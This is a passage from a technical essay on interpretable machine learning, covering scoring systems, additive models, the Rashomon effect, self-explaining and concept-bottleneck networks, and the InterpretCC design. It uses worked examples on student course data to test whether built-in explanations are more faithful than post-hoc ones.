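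Scoring systems are even easier to use. They are weighted sums with small whole numbers as weights, and doctors have drawn them up by hand for decades. Rudin presents one that uses five items to predict arrest within three years. Someone released between the ages of 18 and 24 gets one point, someone aged 40 or over loses one, and the other three items add points for prior arrests. A table then converts the total into a risk. A 22-year-old with no prior arrests has a score of 1 and a risk of 50.0%, while a 45-year-old with none has a score of −1 and a risk of 11.9%. RiskSLIM, the algorithm that produced this system, picks each weight from the whole numbers between −10 and 10 and penalizes every nonzero weight.

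### Additive models, with one prediction worked through

A point score treats everyone between 18 and 24 alike. A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces the points with a curve for each feature:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, say of failing the course, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 100%. The constant $\beta_0$ is the starting value. Each $f_i$ is a function of a single feature, and training determines its shape. If every $f_i$ is a straight line, the result is ordinary logistic regression. Rudin considers straight lines too restrictive for most problems about people. For example, the risk of another arrest falls with age and then levels off, which a straight line can't show.

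Suppose a GAM for the signal-processing course uses three features, and its curves give these values for the student with a 0.90 probability of failing (the numbers are invented):

| Term | Contribution | Log-odds so far | Probability of failing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 1.2 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Irregular study | +0.6 | 1.8 | 86% |
| Weak quiz results | +0.7 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Many video clicks | −0.3 | 2.2 | 90% |

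The contributions are the same in whatever order someone adds them, so there is no need to average over orders as SHAP does. The teacher can also work out how a change would affect the prediction. If better quiz results brought their contribution down to 0, the log-odds would be 1.5 and the probability 82%, a drop of only 8 points. The same change would take a student at 50% down to 33%, because the contributions are constant in log-odds but not in percentages. They are also exact only as a description of the model. They don't show whether working on the quizzes would really make the student more likely to pass, which is a question about cause and effect.

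An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that builds its curves out of very small decision trees. Each tree uses one feature and corrects some of the error that the earlier trees left. The algorithm cycles through the features many times, then adds up the trees for each feature. Each sum is a single step-shaped curve, which the reader can look at instead of thousands of trees.

A neural additive model gives each feature its own small neural network and adds up the outputs. These networks are no easier to understand from their parameters than other neural networks. But each takes only one number as input, so a plot of its output against that number describes its behaviour completely. This approach works only because no network combines features.

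That separation also limits the additive model in the toy case. A yes/no feature has only two values, so a curve for it can't do more than a weight, and the model can't exceed 75% accuracy, like the weighted sum. EBMs can therefore include terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for pairs of features, each of which a reader can view as a coloured grid. A term for A and B restores 100% accuracy, as it did for the weighted sum, and the explanation is still exact.

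A computer can check all 990 pairs of course features quickly enough, but a teacher can't read 45 curves and 990 grids, so the model has to keep only the most useful pairs. Leaving out a real interaction makes the model less accurate. Pairs may also not be enough. If the label were 1 whenever an odd number of three particular features was present, the model would need a term for all three together, and 45 features form 14,190 such triples.

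### Why an accurate simple model might exist

For many datasets, very different models predict about equally well, which Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Rudin's argument relies on this effect and doesn't require the world to be simple.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show the effect in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, using loan data from the US credit-scoring company FICO. FICO had released the data for a competition in explaining black boxes, on the assumption that no readable model would be good enough. Seven kinds of model, including an eight-layer neural network, had average accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, but they relied on the features to different degrees. Scrambling one of the 23 features, an external risk estimate, increased the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but increased the loss of a readable additive model by only 1%. An algorithm also took just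 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree with seven leaves that reached about 72% accuracy.

The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that do almost as well as the best one:

$$\{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ contains every model under consideration, $\hat{L}$ is the error on the training data, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error, and $\theta$ is the tolerance. With $\theta = 0.01$ and error measured as the share of wrong predictions, the set contains every model whose training error is within one percentage point of the lowest. The informal argument is that a large and varied set probably includes a simple model.

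Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into a theorem about a class of complex models and a simpler class inside it. They need the following conditions:

- For every complex model in the Rashomon set, there is a simple model within some small distance $\delta$ of it. Distance here means how much two models' outputs differ across the inputs.
- The loss changes smoothly, so that models within $\delta$ of each other differ in loss by at most $K\delta$, for a fixed number $K$.
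- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models.

Each neighbourhood then contains a simple model that is in the set. If 20 neighbourhoods fit into the set without overlapping, the set contains at least 20 accurate simple models.

The first condition matters most, because if the best complex model has a close simple neighbour, smoothness alone guarantees that the neighbour is nearly as accurate, even if the Rashomon set is tiny. A large set adds more simple models to choose from and allows the neighbours to be further away.

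Semenova and her co-authors also consider the case where nobody knows how the simple models are distributed among the complex ones, by treating them as a random sample. If 1% of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, it takes 5,156. They acknowledge that nobody picks simple models at random and that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data. Their practical advice is that if several standard algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set may be large, and a simple model is probably worth looking for.

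Later work asks why Rashomon sets are so often large. *VAR* (2025) cites a result that finite data always leave several models that nobody can tell apart. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, point to randomness in the labels. Whether a student passes depends partly on illness, luck and other things that no click records. Their explanation goes like this:

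1. Noise makes a model's measured error less certain. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has a loss variance of 0.09. If random events flip a fifth of the labels, the same model looks wrong 26% of the time and the variance is about 0.19.
2. Greater variance makes it easier to fit accidents of the training data.
3. The analyst notices poor results on held-back data and switches to a simpler class of models.
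4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models are close to the best one.

They prove the first step for several kinds of noise, support the second with a bound on the error, and show the fourth on 19 datasets and prove it for decision trees under further assumptions. The fraction in the fourth step rises largely because the simpler class contains far fewer bad models, so the rise alone doesn't show that the best simple model matches the best complex one. Evidence for that has to come from the third step, where the analyst sees the simpler class do at least as well on held-back data.

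Noise can't make up for a class of models that can't fit the pattern in the data. Suppose random events flip a fifth of the labels in the toy case. The network's accuracy falls from 100% to 80%, and the best weighted sum's accuracy falls from 75% to 65%. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 15 but doesn't close because no weighted sum is close to the network.

### Objections and replies

Some researchers doubt that readable models are accurate enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that readable models cannot handle many interesting real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin accepts that such cases may exist but wrote in 2018 that she had never come across one in high-stakes work. She suggests requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how well a readable model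 does on the same task, which would at least show the difference in accuracy on that task.

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, also think that sparse trees and scoring systems often lose accuracy, and they use a black box to recover some of it. Their readable model turns the features into yes/no values, combines them two at a time with operations such as "and" and "or", and counts the votes for each class. They first train an ordinary network, then train the logic model to match both the network's probabilities and the true labels, and then discard the network. Across 20 tabular datasets, balanced accuracy improved by up to 15%, though the benefit varied a lot. The logic model resembles a surrogate, but it makes the predictions itself, so its explanation remains faithful even where it fails to imitate the network, though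 the user may lose accuracy there.

Another objection is that "readable" is too vague a standard to rely on so heavily. *No silver bullet* says that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model, and argues that even these models need explaining. For example, a decision tree might first check whether a student watches the videos and then, on both branches, whether the student attempts the quizzes. It predicts failure for everyone who skips the quizzes. For a student who does neither, the path reads "no videos, no quizzes, fail", although the videos made no difference. The path accurately records the computation, but the reader still has to work out which steps affected the prediction.

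A model can also be too large to understand. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, give or take two. The sparse GAM that Rudin and colleagues built for the FICO data has 11 curves, and a GAM with a curve for each of the 45 course features would have far too many for a busy teacher. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) compare interpretability to the length of the shortest description of a model, and treat it as a tradeoff with the range of patterns the model can express. They also distinguish understanding a model's structure from connecting it to what scientists already know. Most teachers could understand the structure of a tree that splits on "RegPeriodicityDayHour", but not connect it to what they already know.

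Simple models depend on someone first creating good features. They can also take more effort to train, as Billa and colleagues found for methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity. Rudin responds that avoiding a flawed decision about someone's health or freedom is worth an analyst's time.

The Rashomon effect causes a problem for explanations. If hundreds of simple models are equally accurate, two of them may give the same student different reasons for failing. Each explanation is faithful to its own model, but the student may reasonably ask why the university picked that model. Rudin and colleagues see an opportunity in this. Newer algorithms can list all the good sparse trees for a dataset, 1,365 in one example, and let experts choose the one that best fits their knowledge or a fairness requirement. Teachers could choose a tree whose questions mean something to them and lose almost no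 accuracy, though the data wouldn't determine which tree they should choose.

### Why images, audio and text are harder

All of these models need inputs that are meaningful individually, and the pixels of a raw image are not. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each the brightness of one colour at one point. A curve for one of these numbers would be useless to a reader, because if a dog in the photograph moves ten pixels to the left, nearly every number may change while the label stays the same. Pair terms don't help much either, since there are about 11.3 billion pairs and recognising a dog's head depends on thousands of pixels together.

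Audio has the same problem, because one sample is just the air pressure at one instant. Text is a little easier, since individual words have meaning. But a model that adds up one contribution per word can't treat "bad" differently after "not". Adding a contribution for each pair of words could help, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words has almost 50 million pairs.

In 2025 Rudin conceded that neural networks dominate images and language, and attributed this to the low noise in those problems. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so the label involves little chance, and the Rashomon set may be much smaller than for a problem like predicting loan default. Low noise is plausibly part of the explanation. But predicting from a chest X-ray whether a patient will fall ill within a year is very noisy, and a model that adds up one curve per pixel would still do very badly, because no such sum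 comes close to the functions that work. Noise can make the Rashomon set larger, but it doesn't ensure that there are simple models close to the accurate ones, which the 2019 theorem requires.

Rudin's other reply is to change what counts as readable. She writes that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, but that a bird expert explains an identification by pointing at the head or the feathers and comparing them with known examples. In 2018 she described image networks that work similarly. They learn typical parts from the training images, measure how closely parts of a new image resemble them, and predict from a weighted sum of the similarities. She reports that these networks were about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. The final sum is as easy to follow as a scoring system, but the layers that compute the similarities are still an ordinary deep network.

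## The case for neural networks with explanations built in

Rudin's image networks are a compromise between a readable model and a black box. Swamy, Frej and Käser (2023), in *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, recommend a similar compromise wherever people use a model's predictions to make decisions. They argue that engineers should design neural networks that use their explanations in making predictions, rather than explain black boxes afterwards or go back to traditional models such as decision trees.

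They share Rudin's distrust of post-hoc explanations, but they expect people to keep preferring large neural networks because they think the networks' capabilities and ease of use outweigh their opacity. This is mostly a forecast about what people will use. It doesn't show that the signal-processing course needs a network, since its 45 features are already meaningful and someone could try a sparse tree first. The argument is stronger for text, where adding up each word's separate contribution misses too much.

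Swamy and colleagues list five things people need from an explanation. It should arrive within seconds, reflect the network's actual decision process (or at least come with a level of confidence), help the reader decide what to do, make sense to people outside computer science, and stay similar for similar cases. They write that post-hoc methods often take tens of minutes, usually come without any measure of confidence, and can give very different results with a different random seed. An explanation that is part of the prediction arrives with it, so it easily meets the need for speed.

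They claim that their own design, InterpretCC, meets four of the five needs, and that the fifth, actionability, depends on the features people give it. Their argument for consistency is weak. They write that the same experts (parts of the network that specialise in some of the features) will be active for every input, but InterpretCC is designed to activate different experts for different inputs. If a small change in a student's behaviour pushes a feature's score over a threshold, the explanation changes abruptly, which the consistency requirement was meant to prevent.

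### Choosing the evidence before predicting

The most direct way to build in an explanation is to split the network into two parts. A selector reads the whole input and produces a feature mask, and a predictor receives only the features the mask keeps, which serve as the explanation. When the input is text, researchers call the selected extract an extractive rationale. Given the review "a dull plot, but the acting is superb", the selector might keep "acting is superb", and the predictor would have to classify the review from those three words.

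Advocates of this design mainly argue that its explanations are faithful, because the predictor can't have relied on words it never received. The rationale is also easy to read if it is short. But the predictor has less information, and the reader learns which words it used but not how it combined them.

Training the selector is difficult because the data usually give the correct label but don't mark which words to keep, so the selector has to learn from whether the predictor succeeded. Keeping a word is also a yes/no choice, so a slight change in the selector's parameters usually doesn't change which words it keeps. The gradient is then zero and can't guide training. Researchers address this by randomly sampling which words to keep or by using a smooth approximation to the yes/no choice.

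Training the selector and predictor together can also reinforce poor word choices. If the selector starts with unhelpful words, the predictor learns to use them, and the selector then gets little training signal to try others. To prevent this, *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2019) trains a second predictor on the words left out and penalizes the selector if that predictor can still find the label. This is close to using the comprehensiveness test as a training goal.

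FRESH, which Jain and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), avoids training the parts together. As Swamy and colleagues describe it, FRESH uses three models:

1. The first produces an importance score for each word.
2. The second uses these scores to select one contiguous passage.
3. The third sees only the selected passages and learns to predict the label from them.

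The importance scores can come from LIME, gradients or attention (the weights a language model gives to different words in its input). FRESH therefore contains a post-hoc method, but that method doesn't have to be faithful. If the scores misdescribe the first model, the third model receives a less useful passage and predicts less well, but the passage is still its entire input, so the explanation remains faithful. In an ordinary post-hoc explanation, a bad approximation would reduce faithfulness instead.

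Swamy and colleagues object that contiguous passages suit only text, because neighbouring words usually belong together, while neighbouring columns in a table of student data may be unrelated. In their comparison, they let FRESH keep 20% of each news article (about seven words of 35) and 30% of each film review snippet (about two words of seven).

### Weights that change with the input

A self-explaining neural network, or SENN, keeps the weighted sum of a linear model but calculates new weights for every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed the design in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018). In its simplest form, the prediction is

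$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the value of concept $i$ for input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the concept's weight, or relevance, for that input. For example, quiz results might have a large weight for a student who watches every video and a small one for a student who has stopped watching. The concepts can be the original features or ones the network learns. The explanation lists each concept's value and weight, so the reader can add up the terms to get the prediction.

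This formula alone guarantees very little. Suppose a network's risk score for a student is the number of lectures watched late times the number of quizzes missed, so that a student with two late lectures and three missed quizzes scores 6. If the concepts are these two features, the following weights all add up correctly:

| Weight of late lectures | Weight of missed quizzes | Sum | What a reader would conclude |
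|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 6 | Only the late lectures matter |
| 0 | 2 | 0 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 6 | Only the missed quizzes matter |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 6 | Both matter equally |

SENN therefore adds a penalty to the training loss. When the concepts are the features themselves, the penalty is the size of

$$\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)$$

where $\nabla_x f(x)$ is the gradient of the output. The penalty pushes the network towards weights that also describe the effect of small changes. For learned concepts, the formula also takes into account how each concept changes with the features.

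In this example the gradient is 3 for late lectures and 2 for missed quizzes. Weights of 3 and 0 differ from it by 2, and weights of 1.5 and 1 differ by about 1.8. Weights that matched the gradient exactly would give 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 instead of 6, and the smallest possible difference for weights that give 6 is about 1.66. A strong penalty would therefore push training towards a simpler function than the product, even if the product predicts better. With a weak penalty, the weights would add up correctly but would be a poor guide to what would happen if the student missed one fewer quiz.

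SENN can explain its learned concepts by showing typical examples of each. But Swamy and colleagues criticise it for including every concept in every explanation and for not explaining what falls outside the concepts. (They are inconsistent about its faithfulness. A table comparing the designs says the version with learned concepts is only "aligned with concepts", but in their test on artificial data they give the same version a perfect 100.)

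Swamy and colleagues' explanation for one student in the signal-processing course shows the practical difficulty. It lists five learned concepts, with scores of −0.21, 0.08, −0.01, −0.01 and 0.01. Each concept is a grid of 180 importance values, one for each of the 45 features in each of the four weeks. Even if the arithmetic were exact, the teacher still wouldn't know what "Concept 3" means.

Mesomorphic networks, a more recent design for tabular data, don't use learned concepts. One network reads a row of the table and outputs the weights of a linear model, which makes the prediction for that row. A local-fidelity penalty can encourage weights that also predict well for similar rows. The result looks much like a LIME explanation, except that the linear model used these weights to make the prediction. But the weights don't show why the network produced them. Suh and Jha's 2026 logic networks,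 also designed for tables, apply the same rules to every row, so they have no row-specific weights to explain.

### Concepts with names, and comparisons with examples

Concept bottleneck models (Koh et al., 2020) use concepts that people define in advance. One network, $g$, scores each concept from the input. A second model, $f$, predicts the label from these scores alone. For the course, the concepts could be "studies regularly" and "keeps up with the quizzes", and the explanation would be the student's two scores and how $f$ combines them.

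If an engineer trains both parts together, the loss for one student is

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big)$$

The first term measures the error in the predicted label, where $y$ is the true label. The second measures the errors in the concept scores, where $c_j$ is the correct value of concept $j$ according to a person. $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the concept errors. With $\lambda = 0$, the score called "studies regularly" could represent anything that helps predict the label. Instead of training $g$ and $f$ together, the engineer can train $g$ on the concepts first and then train $f$ on its scores, or train $f$ separately on the correct concept values.

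This design lets people correct a model's mistakes more easily than any of the designs above. Suppose the log-odds of failing are $2 - 2.5r - 1.5q$, where $r$ is the score for regular study and $q$ the score for keeping up with the quizzes. A student with $r = 0.2$ and $q = 0.4$ has log-odds of 0.9, or a 71% probability of failing. The teacher knows that this student downloads the lectures and studies them every evening, and so sets $r$ to 1. The log-odds fall to −1.1 and the probability to 25%.

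The concept names make these models easy to understand, but somebody has to supply the correct concept values. Teachers would have to make more than 19,000 judgements to label six concepts for each student in the training set (80% of the 4,012 students). If the concepts leave out something that matters, such as a student's previous knowledge of mathematics, the model will predict less well than a network that can use all the data. Alternatively, the concept scores may carry the missing information without the explanation revealing it, which researchers call leakage.

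Prototype networks, such as Rudin's image networks, explain a prediction by comparing the input with examples. Each prototype is a vector in the network's internal representation, and training replaces it with the vector for the closest patch of a training image. The explanation shows patches of the input beside the matching training patches, with a similarity score for each pair. For a photo of a bird, one pair might be its head and the head of a bird in a training image.

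Example-based designs don't need labelled concepts. However, readers can see that two patches are similar but can't tell whether the network is responding to colour, shape or background. Swamy and colleagues add that researchers have developed these designs overwhelmingly for images, and much less for tables, text or time series.

### InterpretCC with individual features

InterpretCC stands for "interpretable conditional computation". Conditional computation means running only part of a network for each input, which engineers normally do to save time. The language model Mixtral, for example, selects two of its eight expert networks at each layer. InterpretCC makes this choice only once per prediction, because a separate choice at every layer would be much harder to explain.

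The simpler of its two versions, feature gating, is a selector-predictor network for any kind of feature. It works in four steps:

1. The selector reads all the features and gives each one a score.
2. A procedure called Gumbel-softmax turns each score into a number between 0 and 1.
3. A threshold sets the numbers that are too low to zero. The result is the mask.
4. The predictor, an ordinary black-box network, receives the masked features and makes the prediction.

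Swamy and colleagues write the output as

$$f(\mathcal{M}(x))$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the masking step and $f$ the predictor. The version of February 2024 spells out the masking as a multiplication, $f(\mathcal{M}(x) \odot x)$, in which each feature is multiplied by its own mask value. There Swamy and colleagues say that for tabular data the mask contains values between 0 and 1, which indicate how important each feature is. It would be a mistake to take these values too literally, though, since the predictor can learn to multiply a feature by ten after the mask has divided it by ten. It is safer to read the mask as a list of what was available to the predictor.

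For the course data, the same mask applies to all four weeks, so if the explanation includes "total video clicks", the predictor received that student's video clicks for every week so far.

The Gumbel-softmax step solves the problem of training a yes/no choice. If the selector gives feature $j$ the score $a_j$, the step calculates

$$y_j = \sigma\!\left(\frac{a_j + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random numbers drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how gradual the transition is. Suppose $a_j$ is 2 and the threshold is 0.5. Because of the random numbers, the selector keeps the feature 88% of the time and drops it the other 12%, so the network trains both with and without it. Because $y_j$ changes smoothly with the score, the selector can learn from small changes.

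The temperature and the threshold have to be chosen together. Swamy and colleagues say in an appendix that they fixed the temperature at 1, but in the main text of the 2025 version they recommend 10, with a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8. Ignoring the random numbers, a threshold of 0.7 keeps features that score above 0.85 at a temperature of 1 and above 8.5 at a temperature of 10. Both settings may work, because the selector can learn to give higher scores, but copying one number without the other will give a very different mask.

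Nothing so far stops the selector from keeping everything. Training therefore also penalises the size of the mask:

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_j \mathcal{M}_j(x)$$

This resembles the penalty that CORELS puts on each extra rule, but it applies to each student separately. A clear case may need only two features and a difficult one may need ten. Swamy and colleagues argue that the model therefore doesn't have to give up accuracy on difficult cases to be interpretable. However, the extra features make the explanations of those cases harder to interpret, and those are probably the cases in which a teacher would most like a short explanation.

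The penalty doesn't guarantee a short list either. Swamy and colleagues tried two strengths on the signal-processing course, in an experiment where the ordinary network had 97 inputs:

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Active inputs after four weeks | Active inputs after six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8.5 | 37.6 |
| 0.0001 | 2.2 | 31.4 |

With the stronger penalty, a teacher who waited two more weeks would get an explanation about fourteen times as long. The engineer would have to adjust the penalty again for the later date and decide how much accuracy to give up for a shorter explanation.

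Feature gating may also be less adaptive than it sounds. In the February 2024 version, Swamy and colleagues report that on one course the network used 11.8% of the 45 features per student, or about five, and that it only ever used eight features across all students. On another course it used about four per student, drawn from the same nine. Much of the benefit for these courses might therefore come from discarding more than 35 features for every student, which an analyst could also do before training a simpler model.

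### What the list of features leaves out

Swamy and colleagues say that a black-box predictor doesn't make feature gating less interpretable, because the explanation is at the level of features. This is true if the reader only wants to know which features the predictor used. In the toy case with features A and B, the explanation would correctly be "A and B", but it would be the same if the label were 1 whenever both features were present, or whenever at least one was. Unlike an additive model, feature gating doesn't show the reader how the prediction is calculated from the features.

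In Swamy and colleagues' teacher study, the explanation for one student predicted to fail lists two features, the average time between attempts at the same quiz and the total time spent on problems. A teacher can't tell from these names whether the student should take more or less time between attempts, so the researchers added a graph that compares the student with the average passing and failing students. The graph helps, but it describes the students in the course, not the network. If this student resembles the failing students, the teacher will naturally assume that the network counted the resemblance against the student, but nothing in the design ensures that it did.

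The text of both 2024 versions describes a single model that processes all the masked features together, as does the 2025 caption. The 2024 captions instead describe a predictor that handles each active feature separately and averages the results, which would be close to an additive model and much more informative to the reader.

### InterpretCC with groups of features

The other version, group routing, selects whole groups of features and gives each group its own expert network. Every feature belongs to exactly one group. The selector reads all the features and assigns weights to the groups, and the output is

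$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} G(x)_i \cdot f_i\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{G}}(x)_i\big)$$

where $K$ is the number of groups, $\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{G}}(x)_i$ contains only the features in group $i$, $f_i$ is the expert for that group, and $G(x)_i$ is the group's weight. If the weight is 0, the network ignores the entire group. A variant called top-K routing always activates a fixed number of groups, which in the experiments is two.

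During training, Swamy and colleagues use soft masks, which give every group a weight above zero so that all the experts contribute and keep learning. When the network is in use, they switch to hard masks, which set the weights of most groups to exactly zero. Only a hard mask supports the claim that the experts for those groups had no part in the prediction. An appendix to the May 2024 preprint describes a compromise, in which the network predicts with a hard mask during training but learns as if the mask were soft.

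The designers advise grouping features by what the reader would do about them. If a low value on either of two features should lead the teacher to send the same reminder, the two belong in the same group. A feature that fits in two groups can have its own group, or the two groups can merge.

Swamy and colleagues tried three ways of grouping the course features, and only one of them follows this advice closely:

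- The first grouping goes by the research paper that introduced each feature. A teacher who learned that a prediction relied on "the features of Chen and Cui" could do very little with it.
- The second uses six dimensions from research on learning: effort, consistency, regularity, proactivity, control and assessment. Proactivity, for instance, combines how far ahead a student watches videos with how late the student opens new lectures.
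- The third comes from the language model GPT-4, which the researchers asked to act as a learning scientist. This saves work, but 23 of the 44 entries in its answer are under "interaction patterns", which includes everything from clicks on problems to the length of pauses in videos.

For text, Swamy and colleagues sort words into the ten main classes of the Dewey Decimal library system. A language model compares each word with the subject headings, so "school" goes to education and therefore to the social sciences. The class "Language" was active very often in the news data. It also received a high weight for the film reviews, where they suspect it collects words with little relation to any Dewey class. A reader would reasonably think "Language" meant that the text was about language.

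A group of features can also have the wrong name. Swamy and colleagues divide the 30 features of a breast cancer dataset into three groups of ten, one for each of three cell nuclei. The dataset's documentation describes the features as the means, standard errors and largest values of ten measurements, taken over all the nuclei in an image. If the documentation is right, a doctor who reads that a prediction relied on "cell 3" will look for a cell that doesn't exist, even though the network did use those ten features. The mask guarantees which features reach the predictor, but people have to name them correctly.

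### One student's prediction, step by step

Suppose the course network has four groups, and the selector gives them weights of 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08 for the student from the running example. With a threshold of 0.2, only the first two groups remain active. Dividing their weights by their total of 0.80 gives 0.60 and 0.40. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Group | Soft weight | Weight in use | Expert's probability of failing | Contribution |
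|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity of study | 0.48 | 0.60 | 94% | 56.4 points |
| Quiz results | 0.32 | 0.40 | 84% | 33.6 points |
| Video watching | 0.12 | 0 | not used | 0 |
| Forum activity | 0.08 | 0 | not used | 0 |

The contributions add up to a 90% probability of failing, and the teacher would receive something like this:

> This student is likely to fail the course (90%). The model based this prediction on the student's regularity of study (60% of the weight) and quiz results (40%). It did not use the experts for video watching and forum activity.

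The division by 0.80 is an assumption. The formula doesn't require the weights to add up to 1, and the InterpretCC papers don't specify whether they are rescaled after the threshold. Swamy and colleagues describe a softmax over the groups, whose outputs do add up to 1, but only before the threshold removes some of them. A softmax is also a poor match for the recommended threshold of 0.7 to 0.8, because if the weights add up to 1, at most one can exceed 0.7. The actual program may score each group separately.

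Without rescaling, the prediction would be 0.48 × 94% + 0.32 × 84%, or about 72%. The two inactive groups would in effect count towards passing, although according to the explanation they played no part. A network can learn to compensate if it trains under the same conditions, but here it trains with soft masks. If the video expert predicts 60% and the forum expert 50%, the soft-mask prediction is about 83%.

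The teacher also can't tell from the explanation what would happen if the student improved. Suppose better quizzes brought the quiz expert's estimate down from 84% to 34%. If the weights stayed the same, the overall probability would fall from 90% to 70%. But the selector also uses the quiz results, so it might change the weights or activate the video group. With an additive model, the teacher could have worked out the new prediction from the old explanation.

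Ismail and colleagues' *Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2023) uses linear models for some of its experts. When a linear expert handles an input, the reader can follow the expert's calculation as well as its selection. Other inputs still go to deep networks, so the explanations are only partly complete.

### Why the selector stays a black box, and when to use each version

The selector is itself an ordinary neural network, and Swamy and colleagues deliberately left its choices unexplained. They think users want to know which features or concepts a prediction used and how much each one counted, because users can act on that information. They think adding the reasons for the selector's choices would complicate the explanation without helping anyone act.

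The designers acknowledge that a readable selector is possible, for example one made of decision trees, one for each feature or group. The explanation could then show that the network chose regularity because certain features were above or below certain values. With 45 individual features, this would require 45 trees, each of which could refer to any of the features. They expect such a selector to make explanations more complex and perhaps predictions less accurate.

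This seems a sensible choice for a teacher with ten minutes to write to a student, but it is less convincing for someone who has to check the network. If the selector activates the quiz group for most students but forum activity for students who write in French, an auditor would want to know why, and no single student's explanation would hint at the pattern. The selector also reads all the features, so its choice may itself pass information to the prediction. The sentence about unused experts would then be true but misleading.

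Swamy and colleagues stated the guarantee more strongly in the earlier versions than in the final one. In 2024, they wrote that the design lets users say an input received its prediction "because and only because" it belonged to certain categories. In the 2025 version, they wrote instead that the model selected two aspects as important and used no others. The later wording is better because a list of what the predictor received doesn't establish why it reached its conclusion. However, this wording still leaves out what the selector read.

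Swamy and colleagues recommend feature gating when a single feature is enough to act on, for example when a teacher can respond to a student opening the lectures late. Feature gating doesn't require people to group the features. They recommend group routing when features matter in combination, or when a broader concept such as proactivity is easier to act on than any one measurement. Features in the same group share an expert, which can learn how they interact, so A and B should be in the same group in the toy case.

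Group routing takes more work and can require many more networks. For each of the two text datasets, the researchers trained ten separate language models as experts.

Feature gating works badly when every feature matters about equally. Swamy and colleagues give the extreme case of a label that depends on the sum of many independent features. The selector must either keep them all, which makes the explanation as long as the input, or drop some, which makes the prediction less accurate. A plain weighted sum would handle that case perfectly, with an explanation no longer than the input.

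## Are built-in explanations more faithful than explanations added afterwards?

Swamy's conference slides, *Intrinsic User-Centric Interpretability through Global MoE* (2025), claim that existing post-hoc interpretations are not faithful, and that intrinsic ones are faithful but not user-friendly. There is good evidence that post-hoc explanations are often unreliable, but not that they always are. The claim that intrinsic explanations are faithful is true only in a narrow sense, which a network can satisfy with explanations that tell the reader nothing.

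### Explainers that disagree about the same network

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a black box, but researchers can run several explainers on it and check whether they agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods (LIME, SHAP and four that use gradients) on tabular, text and image data. They also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they ran into disagreements between explainers in their work.

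Their simplest measure is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement only counts a feature if both explanations also put it in the same position. Suppose two explainers give these top fives for one student:

| Position | Explainer 1 | Explainer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irregular study | Quiz results |
| 2 | Quiz results | Irregular study |
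| 3 | Video clicks | Video clicks |
| 4 | Delay in opening lectures | Length of pauses |
| 5 | Forum posts | Number of sessions |

The two explanations share three of five features, so feature agreement is 0.6. Only video clicks has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.2. Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagreed on measures like these, and that practitioners mostly resolved the disagreements with rules of thumb.

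In *Evaluating the Explainers*, Swamy, Radmehr and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on student data. For each of five online courses, they applied five explainers to the same networks and students: LIME, two versions of SHAP, and two methods that look for input changes that would alter the prediction. The families of explainers still disagreed about which features mattered, and the choice of explainer affected the result more than the choice of course did. If two courses were analysed with different explainers, a teacher comparing them might therefore be seeing mostly a difference between the explainers.

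Disagreement between explainers doesn't show which one is wrong, or even that any of them is. In the toy case, LIME and two versions of SHAP gave different numbers for the same network because each correctly measured a slightly different quantity. These studies show that "the most important features" isn't well defined. They date from 2022, but the problem comes from the definitions, so newer networks don't remove it.

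Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that the Rashomon effect also applies to neural networks, because equally accurate networks can have contradictory explanations for the same input. Their company, Guide Labs, develops language models with built-in explanations. They propose fixing the list of concepts before training so that every training run uses the same vocabulary. This makes explanations easier to compare, but two runs can still give the concepts different weights.

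### Sanity checks, old and new

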